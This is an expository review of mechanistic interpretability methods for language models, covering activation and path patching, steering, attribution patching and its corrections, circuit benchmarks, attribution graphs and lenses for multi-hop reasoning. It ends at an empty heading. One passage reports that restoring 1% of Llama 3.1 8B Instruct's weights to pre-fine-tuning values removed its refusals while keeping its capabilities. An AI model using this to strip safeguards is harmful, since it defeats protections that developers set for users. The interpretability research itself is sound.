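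The model now prefers 10 as the answer to the five-box problem.

The direct effect, which is the effect of everything except P, is −1 − (−4) = 3 in the table. This is 37.5% of the total, rather than the 25% left over from the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to 9 instead of 8 because P's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Pearl showed that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change goes from three boxes to five with P held at its three-box value, which gives 2 − 4 = −2, and 6 − (−2) = 8. Vig and colleagues were surprised that the two effects nearly added up to the total in their experiments, because the model was nonlinear.

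### Sufficiency and necessity

Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In the example, noising P lowers the logit difference from +4 to −1. This drop is 62.5% of the total effect, compared with 75% for denoising.

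The gap can be much larger. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that depends on two others, A and B.

| How C depends on A and B | Restoring A alone | Damaging A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either one is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Arithmetic often has the first structure. If the corrupted prompt changed both the number of pens at the start and the number given away, restoring either number alone would not recover the correct answer. The second structure also occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

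Patching one component at a time can miss interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for idealised models with simple linear connections and interactions described by cubic polynomials. Single-site patching could not detect 30.0% of the dimensions of this class of models with two sites, or 71.4% with five.

Sufficiency can also be less informative than it sounds, because restoring a component's output also restores the results of all the earlier computation that produced it. For example, restoring the last layer's entire output at the final position always restores the answer but does not show how the model calculated it.

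Both tests also miss any component whose activation is the same for both prompts. In both pens problems, someone gives away 2 pens, so a component that holds this 2 has the same activation in both runs. Patching that component changes nothing, even though the answer depends on it.

### How the metric and the corruption affect the ranking

The 75% in the example depends on the choice of metric. If 10 and 18 are the only plausible answers, the probability of 10 is 98.2% in the clean run, 1.8% in the corrupted run and 88.1% after patching, so patching restores 90% of the probability and 100% of the accuracy. Another component that raised the logit difference from −4 to −1 would score 38% by logit difference, 26% by probability and 0% by accuracy.

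Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that such choices change which components researchers find. One head in Wang and colleagues' circuit makes the correct name less likely. In the corrupted run, the correct name had a probability of 0.03, so patching this head could lower it by at most 0.03. Patching lowered it by 0.022, just short of the cut-off of about 0.027 for detection. The head's effect was detectable in the logit difference, which has no such floor.

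The logit difference can also make a patch that only damages the model look like a partial restoration, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly and the damage can lower that answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the correct and wrong answers' scores separately and comparing several metrics.

The measured effect also depends on how the input is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on factual recall, adding noise to the subject produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In the task with names, the heads that copy the answer normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the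 other.

Even the choice of which word to corrupt had a large effect on which heads were found. Almost every technique found all three name-copying heads when the first mention of the repeated name was changed along with the other name, but most of the three were missed when the second mention was changed instead.

### Path patching

Patching a component changes the input to every later component that reads from it. If patching component A changes the output, A may act through a later component B, or it may act directly while B only amplifies its signal. Path patching distinguishes these cases by replacing A's activation only along chosen routes, so that one later component receives the new value while the others receive the old one.

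Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream, the output is

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

The four $x$'s are copies of the same input, one for each path through the network. To test a claim that only certain paths matter, a researcher keeps the real prompt in the copies for those paths and puts a different prompt into the rest. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

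This method has been applied to induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts B after the next A. In a widely used explanation, a previous-token head passes information to an induction head. In a two-layer model, the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect of two induction heads on prediction error. Adding more paths raised this to 48.6%, which shows that an explanation can include components that matter but omit much of what they do.

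### Steering

Steering adds to an activation instead of replacing it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers usually apply it at every token while the model writes. Adding 8 to P would turn 12 into 20 on the three-box problem and 20 into 28 on the five-box problem, whereas patching in 20 would set P to 20 on both.

Steering works throughout a long text, so it is easier than patching to apply to a whole reasoning trace, as in the experiments with the uncertainty and reflection features. But a change in behaviour does not show that the model normally uses the direction, and a large enough $\alpha$ can push activations to values that no prompt would produce. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which a probe read a concept accurately from a direction, but steering along that direction did not reliably change behaviour.

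### Interchange interventions

None of these methods directly tests what a component represents. In the pens example, patching a component that held the finished answer would also change 18 to 10. An interchange intervention can distinguish such a component from P because it compares the patched model with a proposed algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm first calculates $N$, the number of boxes times the pens per box, and then subtracts the number given away. The hypothesis is that component P holds $N$ for the subtraction. The base problem has 3 boxes of 4 pens with 2 given away, and the source problem has 5 boxes of 6 pens with 3 given away. The researcher runs the model on the base problem but replaces P's activation with the one from the source problem. Replacing $N$ in the algorithm the same way gives 30 − 2 = 28, so the hypothesis predicts that the model will output 28. The model would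 instead output the source answer, 27, if P held the finished answer, or the base answer, 10, if no later computation used P.

Repeating this over $n$ pairs of base problems $b$ and source problems $s$ gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[M_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b) = A_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(b)\right].$$

$M$ is the model, $A$ is the algorithm, and the bracket equals 1 when their outputs agree. Even Q would pass if both problems started with 12 pens, because the algorithm would predict no change. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore reports success rates only for pairs where the intervention changes the output.

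*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory behind the test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same consequences as the matching interventions on the network. The paper shows that patching, ablation and steering can all be described in these terms. A variable need not correspond to a single neuron. For example, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates.

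### Arithmetic in a single forward pass

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were among the first to apply patching to mathematical reasoning. They asked models questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and replaced the output of each attention or feed-forward block, at each token, with its output on a question with different numbers. They generated 50 pairs of questions for each of the four basic operations and six ways of wording the question. Most of the results are for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

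Let $r'$ be the answer to the question the model is processing and $r$ the answer to the question that supplies the patch. They measured the indirect effect of a component $z$ as

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right],$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after patching. The effect is large when the patch makes $r$ more likely and $r'$ less likely.

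The first feed-forward block had a large effect at the numbers. The other largest effects were all at the last token of the question, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and feed-forward blocks around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention carries the numbers to the last token, where the feed-forward blocks produce the result.

One experiment tested this by patching between questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, but patching one that carries the result should not. The table gives the share of the total feed-forward effect that comes from the later half of the layers at the last token, with effects measured on a logarithmic scale.

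| Question and model | Result differs | Result is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| Two numbers, Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Two numbers, LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Three numbers, Pythia 2.8B | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Three numbers, Pythia 2.8B after extra training | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The drop from 40.2% to 4.4% supports the proposal, but the formula probably exaggerates the drop. When $r = r'$, the two terms partly cancel, leaving $\frac{1}{2}(\rho + 1/\rho - 2)$ with $\rho = P^*(r)/P(r)$. A 20% rise in probability then scores only 0.017. When $r$ and $r'$ differ, a 20% rise in the probability of $r$ and an equivalent fall in that of $r'$ score 0.2. The cancellation shrinks small effects the most, so calculating shares doesn't fully correct for it.

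Testing the same blocks on other tasks avoids the problem and shows that they do more than output numbers. The blocks accounted for only 8.7% of the effect when GPT-J had to copy a number from the question, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the neurons in layer 19 by their effect. The top 400 neurons for sums in digits and the top 400 for sums in words overlapped by 50%, but each overlapped with the top 400 for number copying by only 22% to 23%.

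The evidence is weakest for three-number questions, which are the closest to multi-step reasoning. GPT-J answered fewer than 10% of them correctly, so the researchers trained the smaller Pythia model on them, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. After this training, Pythia's later blocks mattered more, but their share of the measured effect fell only from 24.7% to 13.6% when the result stayed the same.

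### From one token to many

All of these answers were single tokens. For most models, Stolfo and colleagues used only numbers up to 300, because the tokenizer splits larger ones. The whole calculation therefore happened in one forward pass, and the researchers could measure a patch's effect directly from the probability of the next token.

In a long reasoning trace, a patch at token 40 can change the next word and everything after it. The patched run and the original then contain different text, so an activation at token 300 in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. If the model gives its answer at token 2,000, the scores for "10" and "18" at token 40 would reveal little about the patch's effect on that answer. Measuring that effect directly takes many rollouts per patch, the kind of heavy computation that leads researchers to use gradient approximations. Single-token questions also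 leave out much of what a long solution involves, such as choosing which operation to perform or noticing a mistake.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a case between the two. They trained a small three-layer model to produce six vectors, called latent thoughts, before its answer instead of writing out steps. The computation spans several positions, but the model does not sample any words during it, so the positions in two runs still correspond. In the simplest task, the model had to calculate $s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1$ and then $s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1$, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

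The intermediate result $s_2$ was readable at all six latent steps. Liang and Pan changed $x_2$ and then restored activations from the correct run, one position at a time. Patching the marker that opens the latent steps, after the second layer, restored accuracy fully. Patching the first latent step restored it to around 80%, and patching the earlier layers of the second step restored it to around 70%. Patching later steps had no effect, and they take this to suggest that the relevant computation happens early.

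However, this is a test of sufficiency, and the answer position can read several latent steps at once, so after a patch at the third step it can still read the wrong value from the first two. In another experiment, blocking the answer position from reading any of the latent steps or the markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Letting it read just one of the first four steps restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps therefore held a usable copy of $s_2$, even though patching them individually had restored nothing.

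## Can gradients replace interventions?

Patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. That is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but not for the neurons of a large model. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of faster methods, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each token as a separate component. At 1,000 forward passes a second, patching them all would take about a month, and averaging over 100 prompts would take more than eight years. Gradients can estimate the effects of all these patches at once.

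### Attribution patching

Let $M$ be the output metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation $a$. Patching changes $a$ to $a + \delta$, so the true effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

For a small change, the metric moves at roughly the rate given by its gradient (a first-order Taylor expansion):

$$M(a + \delta) \approx M(a) + \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

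This estimate, the gradient times the change in activation, is called attribution patching. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give $\delta$ for every component. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, gives every gradient. The number of passes therefore doesn't depend on the number of components.

In the pens example, patching P in the three-box run raised its activation from 12 to 20 and lowered the logit difference from +4 to −1, so the true effect was −5. Suppose that at 12 the logit difference falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in P's activation. The gradient estimate is 8 × (−0.5) = −4, which has the right sign but understates the effect by a fifth because the slope changes between 12 and 20.

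Kramár and colleagues rank all components by estimated effect and then actually patch only the highest-ranked ones. Patching exposes any of these components whose estimate was too high. A component whose estimate was far too low is a worse problem, because it ranks near the bottom and nobody patches it.

The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to edges, the connections between pairs of components, and compared the estimates with the results of exact patching. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been.

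### Where a single gradient fails

Both kinds of error occur with a metric that levels off, such as $M(h) = \min(h, 1)$, which rises with $h$ until $h = 1$ and then stays flat.

| Change in $h$ | True effect | Gradient at the start | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0 to 3 | +1 | 1 | +3 |

At $h = 3$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the component appears not to matter, although without it the model would lose everything the metric measures. In the other direction, the estimate is three times too large. The 2023 study found the same kind of overestimation in the edges with the largest overestimates, where the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards the patched value, so the initial slope exaggerated it.

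Attention often produces flat regions. Suppose a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one token, and patching lowers that token's score by 10. The weight falls to about 4%, but the curve is so shallow at 99.9% that the linear estimate is a fall of only one percentage point. Kramár and colleagues found many important components that attribution patching had ranked far too low for this reason. Their improved method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the layers that follow.

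AtP\* also addresses errors that arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total falls to 0.001, a hundredth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer may keep the two effects from cancelling.

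On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other fast methods tested, and AtP\* improved on it. The remedy for cancellation helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the parts rarely cancel on every prompt. They also patched random groups of the low-ranked components to get a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect they had missed.

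### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a path from a baseline $h_0$ to the actual value $h$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = (h - h_0) \int_0^1 M'\big(h_0 + t(h - h_0)\big)\, dt.$$

With $h = 3$ and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, the correct loss. This always works for a single variable, because the integral of a slope is the total change. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points, which brings back some of the error. Five equally spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) give an estimate of 0.6, and a hundred give 0.99.

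The result depends on the baseline. A baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 2 gives 0, because the metric is the same at 2 as at 3. All three results are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines, just as zero ablation and resampling do. For language models, the baseline is usually the activation on a second prompt.

Integrated gradients can also disagree with patching when there are several components. Suppose the metric is $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ and both components equal 3. If both move from 0 to 3 together, each receives a score of 0.5. But setting either one alone to 0 changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the metric at 1. The scores add up to the total change in the metric, a property called completeness, so they credit both components. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing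 that attributions that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching. In the version that *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes, the researcher blends the input vectors of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Averaging avoids relying on a single point where the gradient may be close to zero. But all components change together as the blend changes, so the score for an edge may differ from the effect of patching that edge alone.

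### Correcting the estimate

The error in attribution patching comes from curvature, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured where the curvature arises. They write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Most of the error came from the response of later layers. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own nonlinearity, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the component alone produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

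Adding the quadratic term takes one extra backward pass, and the term's size relative to the original estimate indicates which components' estimates may be unreliable. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the correction that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale. However, the correction assumes a smooth metric. For $\min(h, 1)$ at $h = 3$, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still 0 with a single step but 0.6 with five.

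A different approach is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many of the errors have the same sign. They measured a sample of components, took the median error and shifted all the other estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

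### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the components of each earlier layer. Its central rule, described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), is that the shares in every layer must add up to the score. A nonlinear function with one input therefore passes its whole share to that input. For $\min(h, 1)$ at $h = 3$, the output is 1, so $h$ receives a relevance of 1, whereas the ordinary gradient is 0.

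AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends the rules to attention and normalization. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows that the calculation can be done in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. In the example, the modified gradient is 1/3 (the output divided by the input) instead of the true slope of 0.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) puts these modified gradients into the attribution patching formula without significant extra computation. This raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, on the task of choosing the right name. The method is still a linear approximation. If patching changed $h$ from 3 to 2, the method would predict a drop of 1/3 in the metric, although the metric would not change.

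### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested such methods on four tasks: choosing the right name, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. A method ranks the parts of the model. The benchmark then keeps only the top-ranked share $k$, patches everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt, and measures

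$$f(k) = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. The table gives the average distance between $f$ and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Ranking method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
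|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients for edges, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

Information flow routes is the only non-causal method here apart from the random ranking. It keeps an edge if the sender's output vector closely resembles the receiver's input vector. It usually beat the random ranking but did much worse than the gradient methods for edges, and on the harder science questions it was no better than chance. Integrated gradients had the best average results in the original comparison, though plain attribution patching did slightly better on the harder science questions.

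Exact patching did badly on Qwen, which seems surprising because the other methods approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge alone, while the benchmark patches many edges together. The benchmark therefore favors rankings that work for joint interventions, and a good score does not show that a method estimates individual effects accurately.

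The benchmark has a second score, the average of $f$ itself, which is higher when the chosen components help the model answer correctly. Entries to a 2025 competition raised this score by combining methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of four methods reached 2.43 on names in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. In 2026, Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 across the benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a score for each component. At every training step it picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ components, patches the rest and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. A single training step would on average give a form of integrated gradients, so the gain comes from continuing to intervene and adjust the scores.

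An average of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the correct answer several times as strongly as the full model. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that work against the correct answer, but it then describes the full model's behaviour poorly. Arora and colleagues point out that this score has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. They added a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether the circuit prefers the correct answer.

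All these tests use the next token as the outcome. To explain refusals, which a separate judge scores from the whole response, the same researchers trained their method with reinforcement learning. This approach is related to the policy gradients that others use for whole reasoning traces. Restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove refusals while keeping the model's capabilities.

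### Attribution graphs

A ranking shows which components matter but not how they work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to one output token (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

The method begins with a replacement model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its features stand in for the block's computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones. The researchers replace the feed-forward neurons with these features and leave attention in place. In an 18-layer test model, this left the most likely next token unchanged in about half of the test cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the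 transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

The researchers then adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. They add error terms that correct the transcoder's mistakes, and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The adapted model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of the error terms, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way internally.

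With these parts frozen, the influence of one feature on another is linear. The total input to a feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, input token or error term, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of $t$'s input with respect to it. Each term is an edge in the graph. This is the activation-times-gradient formula again, and here it gives the exact contribution. The approximation has moved from the gradient to the replacement model: if the frozen model works differently from the original, an exact edge can still describe something that the original does not do.

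Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale the sizes of the edges entering each node to add up to 1, put them in a matrix $A$ and sum over paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Completeness here measures how much of the important input comes from features that remain in the graph. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, and a looser one left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. The researchers then label the features and group those with similar roles by hand.

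### The capital of the state containing Dallas

For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has one path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and another from "capital" features to features that promote naming a capital. Both lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but had little effect on "Texas". Directly inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

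The swap that produced "Sacramento" inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features, which had been identified by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed stronger activation. The swap is good evidence that the model can use whichever place these features represent to choose the capital. It does not show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the direct path.

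The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the changed answers. The intervention fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's output.

| Part of the explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| The answer can depend on the "Texas" features | Tested: swapping in "California" gave "Sacramento" |
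| "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features | Tested by inhibition, though the method can guarantee part of the result |
| Dallas also promotes "Austin" directly | Hypothesis from the graph, which the swap does not isolate |
| Why attention moved information between these words | Not in the graph, because attention is frozen |
| What the error terms contribute | Unexplained |

According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found very similar circuits for such questions in another closed model and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each time by interpreting graphs by hand.

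### How far to trust a graph

In a broader check of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the frozen model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This matters for multi-step reasoning because it makes a long chain of steps harder to trust than a single link.

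An arithmetic example shows how a test can support a graph's outline but not its details. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features tracks the approximate size of the sum and another tracks its last digit. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the approximate size and computed the last digit from 9 + 9. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, with the last digit coming from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

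Freezing attention can leave the most interesting step out of the graph. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on the correct year. It did not show how the model had identified that year as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addressed this by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding these explanations to the graphs. The original method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

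Some of the successes involve effects several tokens later. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" were already active on the line break before the second line. Suppressing them and activating features for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

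Each graph still explains one output token and treats all the text before it as given. In a long solution, the model wrote much of that text itself. A graph for the final answer can trace it back to a number in an earlier sentence, but to find the components that led the model to write that sentence, the researcher must build more graphs for the sentence's tokens.

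## Are intermediate results that can be read inside the model also used?

Researchers call the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas a two-hop question because a model can answer it by combining two facts. They call Texas, which connects them, the bridge entity. Two-hop questions are useful for comparing observation with intervention because the researcher knows what the intermediate result should be. The model also answers in a single forward pass, so no written reasoning complicates the measurement.

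### Early work on two-hop questions

In a 2024 study described in Pan and colleagues' survey, Yang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it in the second hop. Detecting "Texas" inside such a model would therefore not have shown that the model was about to look up the capital of Texas.

Biran and colleagues, in *Hopping Too Late*, found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. Many errors occurred because the model identified the bridge entity so late that few layers remained for the second hop. To test this, they used back-patching, which takes an activation from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier one and runs the rest of the model again. The layers in between can then use a bridge entity that had appeared too late for them. Back-patching corrected some of the wrong answers.

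A model can also answer correctly without using the bridge entity, for example because Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training text. Pan and colleagues cite later work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models formed no internal representation of the bridge entity on questions with such shortcuts. On questions without shortcuts, performance was lower by nearly a factor of three.

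### The Jacobian lens

Researchers often look for bridge entities with a lens, a method that converts an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies $W_U$, the matrix the model normally uses after its last layer to score every token in the vocabulary, to the residual stream at a middle layer. This works only if a concept has roughly the same direction in the middle layer as in the last one. In early layers, the logit lens often produces meaningless fragments.

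In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes with one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The researchers averaged these tables:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\,p,\; i,\; k \ge i}\; \frac{\partial z^{(p)}_{k}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,i}}.$$

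For a passage $p$, $h^{(p)}_{\ell,i}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $z^{(p)}_k$ is the final residual stream at position $k$. The average covers every position $i$, every position $k$ from $i$ onward, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they replace all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

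The result is a list of the words that, in a typical context, the activation would make the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

Attribution patching uses the same kind of gradients but computes them for one prompt. A gradient on one prompt combines an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with how the model uses that activation on that prompt. Averaging across texts keeps the general tendency. The lens is therefore built from causal effects, but those effects come from other texts, so a reading on a new prompt is still only evidence of association.

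The lens also provides the means to intervene. Each word has a lens vector, which is its row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. To replace a concept $s$ with a concept $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

$V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so $c$ contains the amounts of the two vectors in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. For example, suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (5.6, 0.8, 2). The activation is then 5 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector plus a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The swap changes this to 1 times the spider vector plus 5 times the ant vector plus the same remainder, which is (4, 4, 2).

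### Why a better predictor can be a worse lens

An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained these maps to turn each layer's activations into a prediction over the vocabulary. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

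Gurnee and colleagues call this training objective correlational. A map can score well on it by predicting later results of the computation, even if the model has not computed them yet. On a question where the intermediate step was Mars and the answer was red, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward (the paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by their depth in the model). In the earliest layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from a constant it adds regardless of the input.

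*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, attributes the difference to what each method estimates. A regression predicts what the model will represent at the end from what it represents now, so it includes associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian estimates the effect of slightly strengthening what the model already represents, a change too small to set off much further processing.

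Of the three lenses, the Jacobian lens agreed least with the model's next-token prediction through most of the network, and the tuned lens agreed most. But on multi-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often. The logit lens still recovered much of the same content in later layers, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it more useful than the tuned lens for studying intermediate steps.

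### Swapping the intermediate step

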